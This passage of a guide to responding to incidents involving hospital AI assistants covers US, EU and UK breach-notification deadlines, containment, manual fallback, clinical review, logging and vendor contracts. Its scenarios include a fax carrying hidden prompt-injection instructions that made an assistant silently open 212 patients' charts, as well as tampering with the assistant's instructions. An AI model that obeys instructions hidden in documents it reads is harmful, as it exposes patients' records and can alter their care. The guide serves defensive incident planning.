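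A breach counts as discovered on the first day the hospital knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The hospital is treated as knowing once one employee knows. HHS explained in its 2009 commentary that the notification period starts when the incident is first known, even if the investigation has not yet established that it was a breach.

Suppose the malicious fax arrived on 30 November 2026 and an analyst noticed the strange lookups on 5 December. The deadline for notifying patients would be 3 February 2027. If a nurse had noticed another patient's results in a summary on 2 December, the deadline would be 31 January. It is less clear whether an automatic alert that nobody read counts as discovery, because software has no knowledge in the legal sense, but HHS could still conclude that a diligent hospital would have read the alert.

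### How does the threshold of 500 change the report?

Because the fax exposed 212 patients' data, the hospital must notify each patient but doesn't have to notify news outlets. It must also log the breach and report it to HHS by 1 March 2027. If the fax had exposed 500 patients' data, the hospital would have to notify HHS at the same time as the patients, by 3 February at the latest.

The gap between the patient and HHS deadlines can be much longer. If the hospital discovered a 212-patient breach on 2 January 2027, it would have to notify the patients by 3 March 2027 but wouldn't have to report the breach to HHS until 29 February 2028, almost 14 months after discovery.

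The HHS and media thresholds differ slightly. A breach affecting exactly 500 people, all in one state, requires a prompt HHS report but no media notice. So does a breach affecting 900 people split evenly between two states, because neither state has more than 500 affected residents.

### What if the vendor waits until day 50?

Suppose the AI assistant's vendor discovers the log theft on day 0 and tells the hospital on day 50. The hospital's deadline for notifying the 24,000 patients depends on the vendor's legal relationship with the hospital.

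If the vendor is an independent contractor, the hospital normally discovers the breach when the vendor tells it. If the vendor is the hospital's agent, the law treats the hospital as knowing whatever the vendor knows, so the hospital's own 60 days to give notice also start when the vendor discovers the breach.

| Vendor tells the hospital | Deadline if the vendor is an independent contractor | Deadline if the vendor is an agent |
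|---|---|---|
| Day 50 | Day 110 (60 days left) | Day 60 (10 days left) |
| Day 3 | Day 63 (60 days left) | Day 60 (57 days left) |

If the vendor notifies the hospital on day 50, the hospital's deadline shifts by 50 days depending on whether the vendor is legally its agent. If it is, the hospital would have ten days to obtain the logs, identify patients and send 24,000 letters. If the vendor gives notice on day 3, the difference is only three days, and the legal question is almost irrelevant.

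The deadline may be earlier than the table shows if the hospital could have found out about the breach sooner. For example, if newspapers named the vendor as a victim on day 20 and the hospital didn't ask about it, HHS could argue that a diligent hospital would have known soon afterwards.

The vendor's notice on day 50 is within its own 60-day limit, but it may still be unreasonably late. The vendor can give notice before it finishes its investigation, but it must identify the affected people as far as possible and send further information promptly as it becomes available. A contract can set a much shorter limit, such as the 72 hours suggested in sector guidance.

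Federal common law determines whether a vendor is a hospital's agent, whatever the contract calls it. HHS's 2013 commentary focuses on the hospital's right to control how the vendor does its work. The vendor is probably an agent if the hospital can give it instructions as the work proceeds, and probably an independent contractor if the hospital can only change the contract or sue for breach. A clause that lets the hospital direct the vendor's engineers during an incident helps with containment, but a lawyer could also use it as evidence of agency. Hospitals that need the clause should keep it and plan for the earlier deadline.

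An extra company can lengthen the delay before patients are told. If the logging company discovers the theft and every company is an independent contractor, the logging company has up to 60 days to tell the vendor, the vendor has up to 60 days to tell the hospital, and the hospital has up to 60 days to tell patients. These limits add up to 180 days, although an unreasonable delay at any stage would still break the rule.

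### What if the hospital doesn't have all the facts?

The hospital can send a first letter with the information it has and follow it with another. Each letter must use plain language and include, as far as possible:

- what happened, with the dates of the breach and its discovery;
- the types of data involved;
- what patients can do to protect themselves;
- what the hospital is doing to investigate, reduce harm and prevent another breach;
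- how to ask questions.

For the fax incident, the first item might read: "A letter sent to the hospital contained hidden instructions that caused a computer program to open your record." A patient doesn't need to know what prompt injection is. The hospital shouldn't say that nobody read the record unless the logs support that.

The hospital sends each notice by first-class mail, or by email if the patient has agreed to it. If 2% of the 24,000 addresses are out of date, 480 people won't receive theirs. Once ten or more people are unreachable, the hospital must post a notice on its home page for 90 days or publish one in major local media. Either notice must include a toll-free number that stays open for at least 90 days. Callers can ask whether the breach involved their data, which may help the hospital identify people in the 150 unresolved sessions. At the same 2% rate, only about four of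 the 212 letters would fail, and staff could phone those patients.

Police can delay the notices if sending them would impede a criminal investigation or damage national security. A written request delays them for the period it specifies. A spoken request delays them for no more than 30 days unless a written one follows, so a call from the FBI on day 55 could delay the letters until day 85. The hospital must record the call and the official's name.

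### Which federal rules are still pending?

A proposed change to the HIPAA Security Rule would require a business associate to tell the hospital within 24 hours of activating its contingency plan. The proposal isn't in force, and until it is final, a hospital can get that deadline only by contract. HHS published the proposal on 6 January 2025, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026), and has since moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. HHS also changed the rule's status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). In November, the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) still treated the rule as a proposal.

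HHS did finalise a separate set of changes to the Privacy Rule, which appeared on 19 November 2026 and take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Hospitals then have 180 days to comply, until mid-July 2027 (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The main changes concern patients' access to their own records, including a 15-day limit for responding to requests.

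These changes don't alter the 60-day breach deadlines, which are in a different part of the regulations, but they could affect what counts as a breach, because that depends on what the Privacy Rule permits. HHS's original 2021 proposal would have relaxed the minimum-necessary standard for some care coordination, so a privacy officer should check the final wording before updating the assistant's access policy.

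The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require covered organisations to report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours of when they reasonably believe a qualifying incident has occurred, and within 24 hours of paying a ransom. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, although hospitals can do so voluntarily.

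CISA's 2024 proposal covered hospitals with at least 100 beds, which would include the 400-bed example hospital. The revised text isn't public, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), so the final scope may differ. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said officials had worked to fit the rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Hospitals can't yet tell whether one report will satisfy both CISA and HHS.

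### When do state laws set an earlier deadline?

Every US state has a breach notification law, and a hospital may have to follow the laws of several states if its patients live in different places. Three examples show how much they vary:

| State | What triggers the duty | Who must hear, and when |
|---|---|---|
| California | Unauthorised access to medical information at a licensed hospital | The patient and the state health department, within 15 business days |
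| New York | A cybersecurity incident with a material effect on a hospital | The state health department, within 72 hours |
| Texas | A breach affecting at least 250 residents | The attorney general, within 30 days |

California's rule matters most for silent access. The state's health code counts access as unauthorised if there is no direct need for it for diagnosis, treatment or another lawful use. The 212 lookups fit this definition quite well, although state regulations also let a hospital consider whether the incident compromised the data. If the hospital were in California and detected the lookups on 5 December, notices would be due around 28 December, more than five weeks before the HIPAA deadline.

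In Texas, an incident affecting 212 patients would fall below the threshold for notifying the attorney general, but the theft of logs covering 24,000 patients would be well above it if most of them lived there. New York's 72-hour deadline could pass before the hospital knows whether the letter exposed anyone's data, so the on-call lead needs to call a lawyer on the first night.

### When do the FDA and FTC rules apply?

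The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, a hospital must report it to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. For a serious injury, the report normally goes to the manufacturer. A data leak alone doesn't trigger this duty.

An assistant that only summarises faxes may not be a medical device. US law excludes administrative software and some tools that support a clinician's decision, provided the clinician can check the basis for a recommendation. A program that detects tumours in scans is much more likely to count as a device. Some AI summaries are hard to classify, particularly if they recommend a treatment. If an altered summary leads to a serious overdose, the hospital should ask the vendor and a lawyer that day whether the product is a device, and should investigate the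 overdose as a patient safety incident whatever the answer.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a Health Breach Notification Rule for companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. For example, a patient might copy test results into a consumer health app that has no contract with the hospital. If a thief steals the app's chat logs, the app company must notify its users within 60 days. It must notify the FTC at the same time if the breach affects 500 or more people. The rule doesn't apply to the example hospital, or to its vendor when the vendor is handling the hospital's data as a business associate.

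### How do the EU and UK rules compare?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a hospital must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The UK's version sets the same deadline for notifying the Information Commissioner's Office. Neither has a 500-person threshold, so an EU or UK hospital that noticed the 212 lookups on Saturday night would have until Tuesday night to report them, and could send the details in stages.

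A European hospital has to tell patients only if the breach is likely to create a high risk for them, so it could report the silent lookups to the authority without writing to the 181 patients. In the US, HIPAA could require a hospital to write to those patients within 60 days but let it wait until the following year to tell HHS.

A vendor must tell an EU hospital about a breach "without undue delay", but there is no fixed number of days. European regulators consider the hospital aware once the vendor has informed it, so if the vendor called on day 50, the hospital's report would be due by day 53.

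The EU AI Act will also require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health. Providers must generally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death. A hospital that uses the system must tell the provider immediately. The original start date was 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those that triage emergency patients, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A fax summariser may fall into neither group.

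## How does care continue while the AI system is off?

Faxes and portal messages keep arriving at the example hospital during an incident. If the hospital switches off the assistant, a referral asking for an urgent scan could wait unread overnight. If it leaves the assistant on, a manipulated summary could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong dose. Either choice can harm patients, so containment needs a clinician's judgement as well as a security officer's.

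### How much should the hospital switch off?

| Restriction | Harm it prevents | Harm it may cause |
|---|---|---|
| Staff check every output | Staff act on false summaries | Checkers miss omissions, work slows, and the assistant can still open charts |
| Read-only use | The assistant changes records or sends messages | Staff have to file and send everything, and the assistant can still open charts |
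| No record access | The assistant opens more charts | Summaries lack the results and allergies in the chart |
| Full shutdown | The assistant makes any new error or lookup | Urgent letters wait unread |

Removing the AI system's access to records can mislead staff if the software doesn't show the change. Staff who read "kidney results: none found" in a summary could conclude that the patient has had no test. The vendor's software should instead display "record lookup is off".

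Checking every output, which seems the mildest restriction, may take almost as long as working without the assistant. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that draft clinical notes, reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. At that rate, checking the example hospital's 150 daily fax summaries would take about 11 hours, although editing a visit note is a somewhat different task from checking a fax summary.

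Human review also misses some errors. In notes produced by speech recognition, it cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions are particularly hard to spot because a nurse would have to read the original fax to find one. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even physicians with training in AI. Human review therefore works better for an assistant that makes occasional mistakes than for one under attack.

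When a fax carries a prompt injection or someone steals an EHR credential, the first step is to remove record access. After a log theft, shutting down the AI system helps only if the intruder might still be able to read new sessions.

### Who decides at night?

As in the earlier playbook, the on-call security lead can block record lookups without approval, but needs approval from the incident commander and the clinical safety lead to stop the summaries. The security lead can also hold outgoing messages without approval.

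If either of them doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the security lead and the night nursing supervisor can decide together, once the supervisor has made sure that someone is reading the faxes. If the two disagree, they can use the rule in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's model committee charter, which puts patient safety above other risks. A hospital whose assistant delivers urgent test results should also involve the supervisor before blocking lookups.

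### What do studies of hospital outages show?

The best evidence comes from ransomware attacks on US hospitals, which disabled much more than one AI assistant. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked these attacks to Medicare claims. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient volume fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital mortality rose by 34–38%.

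An earlier manuscript by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found a larger rise during the most severe attacks, when hospitals diverted ambulances or delayed scheduled care. It found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge.

*Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) covers 316 reported harms, 132 from published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. Two groups of patients stood out. One had time-critical conditions, such as stroke, cardiac arrest and major trauma. The other, which included people with cancer or diabetes, depended on digital systems and could deteriorate quickly. The reports can't be used to estimate how often these harms occur.

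Shorter outages cause problems too. Mehta, Sloss and colleagues (2019) reviewed 47 patients in a London critical care unit whose prescriptions moved to paper during an unplanned outage, and found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy record. *Effects of Electronic Health Record Implementation and Barriers to Adoption and Use*, a review, cites a comparison in which surgical patients exposed to EHR downtime spent 10% longer in the operating room and stayed 4% longer afterwards.

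A planned outage can go more smoothly. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes 90 minutes of night-time maintenance at a hospital with 1,936 inpatients. Staff used an emergency record viewer and issued 22 prescriptions through a backup system. The prescriptions took an average of 18 minutes 40 seconds to carry out. An unplanned weekday outage would be much harder to manage.

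None of these figures applies directly to the loss of one assistant. When only the fax assistant is off, a nurse can still open the chart, order a drug and view a scan. Losing those functions seems to cause much of the harm in a full outage. *When all computers shut down*, a study of an attack on a teaching hospital, found that clinical activity rose by 30% when the records and laboratory systems returned and by 50% when the imaging archive did. Even a cyberattack can have a fairly small effect on admissions. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected English hospitals.

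Studies of AI-drafted replies to patients give a better idea of what staff lose when a writing aid is off. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts, edited nearly all those they did use, and didn't consistently save time. In a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians started from the draft for 529 of 919 messages (58%), but used more than a tenth of the draft's text for only 227 (25%).

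Switching off a drafting tool therefore probably does little harm. The risk is greater if staff rely on the assistant to identify urgent faxes, because a delay could then affect the time-critical patients Straw and colleagues describe. No study appears to have measured what happens to patients when a hospital loses a single assistant of this kind.

### A fallback for the example hospital

Suppose the hospital receives 120 portal messages a day as well as its 150 faxes. These volumes and the working times below are invented. While the assistant is off, an intake nurse spends one minute looking at each new item, within 30 minutes of its arrival. This takes 4.5 hours a day. At night, the nursing supervisor checks both queues every half hour, and an automatic portal reply tells patients to phone about urgent symptoms.

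The nurse marks an item as urgent if it contains:

- a critical test result or a suspected cancer;
- new chest pain, trouble breathing, heavy bleeding or thoughts of suicide;
- a drug change for someone who is in hospital or has a visit within two days;
- a request that needs an answer that day.

The nurse phones the responsible clinician about each urgent item, because a forwarded message could sit unread in another queue. A keyword search can move messages containing "chest pain" to the top of the list, but a patient might write "my chest feels tight", so someone still has to read every message.

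Clinic staff deal with the rest. They file the original letter and add one line saying what needs doing. They shouldn't retype drug doses or test results, since copying them by hand creates new errors.

Staff also need to know that the assistant is off. A blank panel is dangerous because it looks as if no letters have arrived. The screen should show a message such as "Off since 22:40. The intake nurse is reading faxes. Next update at 07:00." The supervisor also phones each charge nurse, who repeats the message at shift handover.

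Staffing limits how long manual work can continue. Suppose 150 faxes and 120 portal messages arrive each day, and that without the assistant a fax takes six minutes instead of two and a message takes four instead of two. The extra work is 150 × 4 + 120 × 2 = 840 minutes, or 14 hours a day, which is a full day's work for two nurses with seven working hours each.

The Council asks hospitals to assess the effect of losing an AI system for one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and one week. The example hospital's plan is:

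| Time off | Staffing |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The supervisor looks for urgent items; routine letters wait |
| 24 hours | Two nurses move from other duties |
| 72 hours | The same two nurses continue, and managers arrange temporary staff |
| 1 week | Temporary staff take over, or routine letters fall behind |

If one of the two nurses has to return to a ward on day four and nobody replaces them, the hospital is seven hours short each day, enough to leave 70 faxes without a full reading. The remaining nurse still has time for the 4.5 hours of urgent sorting. Planning for a week without the AI system is reasonable. *Nearly half of healthcare ransomware attacks disrupt hospital services* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that about 16% of 374 attacks disrupted operations for at least that long.

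### Lost skills and shared models

The fallback depends on staff still being able to do the work without AI. The Council warns that long reliance on AI can erode this ability, but the clinical evidence is mixed and comes mainly from colonoscopy. Sánchez cites a study in which doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI became routine. The study compared two periods, so other changes between them may have contributed to the drop.

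Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for patients' characteristics and other factors. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest decline.

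Nurses may forget which clinic handles which referral, and those hired after the assistant came into use may never have learned.

The staffing plan can also fail if several products stop at once. Suppose the hospital's fax assistant, visit-note tool and portal reply tool all run on the same rented model, and a serious flaw in it forces the hospital to stop all three. Each fallback may then depend on the same two spare nurses. If the visit-note tool saves 60 clinicians 40 minutes a day each, losing it adds 40 hours of work to the 14 hours for faxes and messages.

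The incident commander therefore needs a list showing which model each product uses, and an order for assigning spare staff to cover the products' work. Urgent faxes and messages should come before visit notes, which clinicians can shorten for a few days. A fax containing a prompt injection doesn't justify stopping all three products unless the others also process it.

### Which patients' care may have changed?

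The clinical look-back is a search for treatment decisions that the incident may have influenced. Its size depends on the incident:

- **Injected fax:** clinicians check the summaries from the 14 sessions that read the letter, and anything staff did because of them.
- **Stolen EHR credential:** they review any care based on entries that the thief changed or deleted.
- **Stolen logs:** they normally have nothing to review, because the theft didn't alter anyone's care.

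Tampering with the assistant's standing instructions would lead to the largest look-back. In the earlier example, the tampering went undetected for four days and affected 600 summaries. The clinical safety lead gets a list of the summaries and who saw each one from the inference log. An analyst then searches the EHR for notes, orders and messages that those staff later entered for the same patients, and for sentences copied from the summaries.

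This search misses decisions that nobody made. If a summary left out a request for an urgent scan, the chart may contain no order to find. Someone therefore has to look at all 600 original letters, which takes ten hours at one minute each. The result, again with invented numbers, might be:

| Priority | What the search found | Summaries | Finish review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A prescription, discharge or cancelled test followed, or the letter asked for urgent action | 84 | Same day |
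| 2 | Staff copied the text into a note or sent it to a patient | 216 | Within three days |
| 3 | A routine letter with no visible action | 300 | Within two weeks |

At ten minutes each, the first group takes 14 hours, so four clinicians could finish it in an afternoon. They should read each letter and decide what it calls for before they look at the summary. Sánchez proposes this order for any use of AI advice, to keep the system's answer from anchoring the clinician's judgement. Nobody has tested how well it works in a look-back. A reviewer who finds a possible overdose should phone the treating doctor immediately instead of waiting for the full list.

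### Correcting the record and telling patients

Staff should correct a false note without deleting it. A later doctor may need to know why a colleague chose a particular dose, and investigators need to see what that colleague read. The treating clinician adds a dated correction next to the original, for example: "The summary of 3 December left out a low kidney function result. See the original letter. Dr Shah reduced the dose on 7 December."

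The false text may also have reached discharge letters, the problem list or another hospital, so staff have to send corrections there too. The EHR team should block the assistant from retrieving the old note, as it would with a malicious letter.

The treating clinician phones any patient whose care may have changed and explains what happened, what the patient should do now and who will follow up. Patients who received a wrong portal reply need a call even if their chart is correct, because they may have changed a dose at home. These calls are separate from any breach notice and shouldn't wait for it.

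### When can the assistant return?

Passing the technical tests isn't enough for the assistant to return to clinical use. The incident commander and the clinical safety lead should also confirm that:

- clinicians have finished the priority 1 reviews and contacted the patients who need a change in treatment;
- the assistant can't retrieve any note known to be false;
- every fax and message from the outage has an owner;
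- staff know which functions are back, and the intake nurse can resume work if the assistant fails again.

Staff can check the third condition by counting letters. If the fax server received 453 letters in three days, and staff have filed 430 and have 20 waiting, three are missing. Someone has to find them before the hospital closes the manual queue. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of pathology experts in Austria, similarly recommends a structured reconciliation after downtime and a named person for each "go/no-go" decision.

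## What must be arranged before an incident, and how prepared are hospitals?

The example hospital has to set up logging, give each tool its own account and agree contract terms with the vendor before an incident. When the vendor phones at night to report a stolen key, the hospital can still call in staff, find a lawyer and suspend an account, but it can't recreate last month's missing logs, work out which of three tools used a shared account, or renegotiate the contract.

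### Finding the assistants and their keys

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's April 2026 guide to third-party AI suggests several ways to find AI tools already in use. Staff can search network traffic for connections to known AI services, check software lists for AI packages, and compare the hospital's medical devices with the FDA's list of AI-enabled ones. They can also review past exceptions that let a department use a particular tool.

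These searches work best for tools that hospital computers contact directly. They could miss the example hospital's fax assistant, because the vendor's servers contact the model provider and the hospital's network records show only traffic to the vendor. They could also miss an AI feature that an existing supplier turns on in an update, which the Council says has happened with EHR systems and medical devices. To find these tools, the hospital has to ask its suppliers about AI features and read their release notes.

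The next job is to list each assistant's non-human identities. The Council's May 2026 governance guide includes service accounts, API keys, OAuth credentials, machine certificates and the tokens that systems use to identify themselves to each other. For each one, the example hospital records:

- its name, its purpose and the employee responsible for it;
- where the secret is stored, but never the secret itself;
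- which records it can open, and from which network addresses;
- when it expires;
- who can revoke it, with a phone number that works at night;
- what stops working when they do;
- when someone last tested this.

Responders will probably first need the entry on what stops working, to determine whether they can suspend an account immediately or have to arrange phone calls for urgent test results beforehand.

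### A separate account for each assistant

Giving each AI product its own EHR account makes an incident easier to contain and investigate. If the fax assistant, the visit-note tool and the portal reply tool share one account, suspending it after its credential is stolen stops all three products. An analyst who finds a strange lookup in the access log also can't tell which product made it.

The log also has to identify the person behind the request, so the Council says AI systems must not run under shared human accounts. An entry in the example hospital's log might read "fax-assistant, for nurse 2217, session 0417". The entry for an overnight batch, which no nurse starts, would name the manager who approved the job. An analyst could then tell whether a nurse or an assistant opened 20 strangers' charts without comparing timestamps.

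The Council also prefers that, where possible, systems issue credentials when needed instead of relying on long-lived ones. If a credential lasts ten minutes, a thief who finds it in an old support ticket cannot use it because it has expired. Short-lived credentials give less protection against an intruder inside the vendor's live system, who may be able to request new ones.

### Logs with less patient data in them

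Investigators need detailed logs, but these contain the patient data that a thief wants. The example hospital reduces this conflict by asking the vendor to keep the logs in two stores.

| | Index | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | Time, session, assistant, staff member, document number, tool, lookup reference, number of records returned, software versions, destination of the output | Prompts, lookup results, answers and any recorded reasoning |
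| Kept for | 12 months | 30 days |
| Who can read it | Security and audit staff | Two named people, with a record of each search |

The lookup reference is a random number that the EHR, or the software connecting it to the vendor, creates for each lookup. The EHR access log stores it next to the patient's name, while the vendor's index stores only the reference. Hospital staff can then match entries in the log and the index exactly, but a thief with only the index can't tell whose chart the assistant opened.

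Replacing the patient number with an ordinary hash would be much weaker. A seven-digit number has only 10 million possible values, so a computer could quickly hash all of them and look for matches.

If the assistant summarised a fax without opening a chart, hospital staff can use the document number to find the original. The hospital should still protect the index as PHI, since its dates and document numbers relate to individual patients.

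In the earlier log theft, a forgotten debugging copy exposed the full text of 57,000 sessions. With this design and no such copy, the thief would have gotten the text of about 9,500 sessions and only index entries for the rest. But investigators lose the exact prompts after 30 days, which makes a slow attack harder to reconstruct.

The Council wants hospitals to keep AI output that informed a clinical decision for as long as they keep the medical record. The example hospital can do this by filing the summary in the patient's chart, so the vendor doesn't have to keep the prompt for years. The Council also warns that updates may reset security settings to their defaults, so someone should check the log settings after every update.

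### Testing the stop control

An assistant's off switch may block new requests but let the current one finish. To find out, staff can use a test copy with synthetic patients. They start a task that needs 20 lookups, stop it after the third and check four things:

- how many more lookups the EHR records;
- whether any waiting message goes out;
- whether investigators can open the saved session;
- whether anything resumes after a restart.

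The example hospital allows one more lookup, in case one was already in progress. Nothing may be sent out, and a person must approve any restart. The on-call security lead should run the test, because a manager's login may have permissions that the night staff lack.

The Council recommends a graduated response: limit the rate of use, restrict inputs or outputs, remove some capabilities, and finally shut the system down. It also recommends a plan for continuing care at each level. The hospital should ask about these controls before buying, because a product that can only be turned on or off can't support a graduated response.

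### What should the contract say?

The table gives terms for the example hospital to seek and more modest ones for a small hospital, which the Council defines as one with fewer than 200 beds.

| Term | Example hospital | Small hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident | By phone within 24 hours of discovery | Within 72 hours |
| Access to logs | Index within 24 hours, full text within three days | An export button that staff have tried before signing |
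| Preserving evidence | Deletion stops as soon as the vendor discovers an incident | Deletion stops when the hospital asks |
| Retention | Full text for 30 days, with no extra copies | The shortest standard setting that leaves time to investigate |
| Subcontractors | Same duties, with deadlines running from the subcontractor's discovery | A current list, and the same duties for each company |
| Counting patients | A list of affected sessions and people within ten days, at no charge | A searchable export, which hospital staff use to do the count |

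The Council's two guides give different deadlines for notice. The governance guide sets an outer limit of 72 hours for breaches of customer data. In the third-party guide, the Council suggests 24 to 48 hours for security incidents and two days in its sample BAA language. The Council's sample commercial contract sets a two-hour deadline for critical incidents.

The difference matters most when a vendor discovers a theft in progress. In the stolen-key example, the thief made about 81,000 reads in the three busiest days. At that rate, the thief would make about 2,250 more reads during a two-hour delay and about 81,000 more during a 72-hour delay.

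Delays also add up along the chain of companies. If the logging company takes 72 hours to tell the vendor, and the vendor takes 72 hours to tell the hospital, six days pass. By then, a seven-day log would contain only one day of records from before the discovery. The contract should require the company that discovers the incident to stop deleting logs immediately, without waiting for the hospital to ask.

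None of the 17 sample commercial clauses in the Council's guide does this. The closest requires the vendor to supply system logs and forensic support. Another clause could lead the vendor to destroy evidence, because it requires the vendor to return the hospital's data when the contract ends and then delete its own copies, including backups and logs. A hospital that cancels the contract after a breach could trigger that deletion. The contract should also bar the vendor from destroying anything related to an incident until the hospital agrees in writing.

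The sample right to audit the vendor requires 30 days' notice, which is too slow for an emergency. If the vendor keeps logs for only 30 days, every entry from before the notice would be gone by then, so the hospital needs a separate right to obtain logs during an incident.

Some of the sample language is more useful. One clause requires the vendor to get the hospital's approval before changing how or how long it stores PHI, which should cover an engineer's 180-day debugging copy. Another lets the hospital keep a vendor disconnected after a serious incident until the hospital is satisfied with the repairs. If an intruder may have compromised the vendor's infrastructure, the vendor must also supply an independent penetration test, in which specialists try to break in.

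### What can a small hospital realistically get?

The Council lists six priorities for small hospitals:

- no training on patient data without written permission;
- equivalent duties for subcontractors, which the vendor must name in advance;
- deadlines for incident notices, and a duty to cooperate;
- notice of updates, with the ability to delay or reverse major ones;
- evidence of security testing;
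- return and secure destruction of data when the contract ends.

Small hospitals may struggle to get even these terms. The Council reports that some vendors offer one-sided contracts or refuse to sign a hospital's BAA. There appears to be no published data on which terms small hospitals obtain, so the right-hand column of the table is a judgement. Vendors can give 72-hour notice, list their subcontractors and pause deletion on request at little cost. They are much less likely to agree to two-hour notice, free forensic work or a penetration test for one small customer.

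A small hospital may get more from choosing the right product than from negotiating. If a vendor offers a 30-day retention setting and an export button, the hospital can get both without a special clause. It should turn down a vendor that won't sign any BAA for work involving PHI. If a vendor will sign but won't provide logs, the hospital could use the assistant without giving it access to patient records, which would limit what staff might later have to investigate.

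The hospital should also call its cyber insurer before an incident. The Council advises asking whether the policy covers AI incidents and whether the hospital has to disclose the AI systems it uses.

### A two-hour exercise: a stolen key and exposed logs

In a tabletop exercise, staff talk through an invented incident while a facilitator gives them new facts. The Council wants security, operations and clinical staff to take part along with vendors. The example hospital invites the night nursing supervisor, an engineer from the vendor and everyone named in its playbook. A small hospital could manage with five people, one of them playing the vendor.

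| Minute | New fact | Decision | Two points if the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Friday, 21:10. A caller reports a stolen key and texts a link for reconnecting | Is the call genuine? | Ignores the link and calls the vendor's number on file |
| 15 | 21:40. The vendor confirms that a thief has the EHR credential. Forty faxes are waiting | What stops, and who reads the faxes? | Suspends the account and names a reader |
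| 30 | 22:30. An old token still opens a test chart | Is the thief locked out? | Ends all sessions, revokes the tokens and tests again |
| 45 | Saturday, 09:00. The EHR access log shows reads from an unlisted address, starting 12 days ago | How far back should the search go? | Starts from the earliest possible date of theft |
| 60 | 11:00. The thief also opened the logging company's search page. Old sessions delete at midnight | What must the vendor do today? | Gets written confirmation that deletion has stopped |
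| 80 | Monday, 09:00. The oldest session is 170 days old, although the limit was 30. The vendor offers to delete everything | Should the hospital accept? | Refuses until staff have checked an evidence copy |
| 95 | 14:00. The vendor offers a new credential but can't explain the break-in. Clinics want the assistant back | Should the hospital reconnect? | Waits, and extends the manual cover |
| 110 | Tuesday, 10:00. The thief read 5,200 patients' charts, and 21,000 patients appear in the logs. A reporter calls | How many patients did it affect? | Gives a range and says that staff are still counting |

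The correct range in the last row is 21,000 to 26,200. The lower figure applies if everyone whose chart the thief read also appears in the logs, and the higher one if none of them do.

An observer gives two points when the right person makes the right decision before the next fact arrives. A decision earns one point if it is late, needs a hint or comes from someone without the authority to make it. A missed decision earns nothing. The maximum is 16, but a team fails regardless of its score if it leaves the stolen credential active, lets the logs expire or leaves urgent faxes unread. Without this rule, a team could score 14 after losing the evidence it needed to identify patients.

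Discussion alone won't reveal a disconnected phone number or a broken export button, so during the week before the exercise, the security lead should suspend a real test account and the vendor should export the log of one synthetic session. The observer records how long each takes so the hospital can compare them with the following year's times.

### How often should hospitals practise?

The Council wants hospitals to test manual fallback procedures at least once a year, and more often for high-risk systems. It also wants annual tests of the controls that stop an AI agent. In the third-party guide, the Council recommends a tabletop exercise before an AI system goes live and regular exercises with vendors afterwards.

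Practising one of the Council's six incident categories each year would take six years, so a hospital has to combine them to cover each one every two years. The exercise above covers supply chain compromise and privacy breach in the first year. In the second, an exercise with a malicious fax could cover model compromise and unauthorised action by an agent. A shorter session in either year could cover data poisoning and model failure, using a corrupt laboratory feed that makes a model less accurate.

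A two-year cycle is reasonable for complicated decisions but too slow for details that change often. The example hospital spends a few minutes every three months calling the vendor's emergency number and suspending a test account.

### How prepared are hospitals?

The most specific recent figures come from a survey of 151 healthcare leaders by Paubox, a company that sells secure email to healthcare organisations. In *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, Pogorelec (2026) reported on 5 November that seven in ten respondents had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without IT or security staff knowing. The tools were scripts, automations and connections that employees had made with AI coding assistants.

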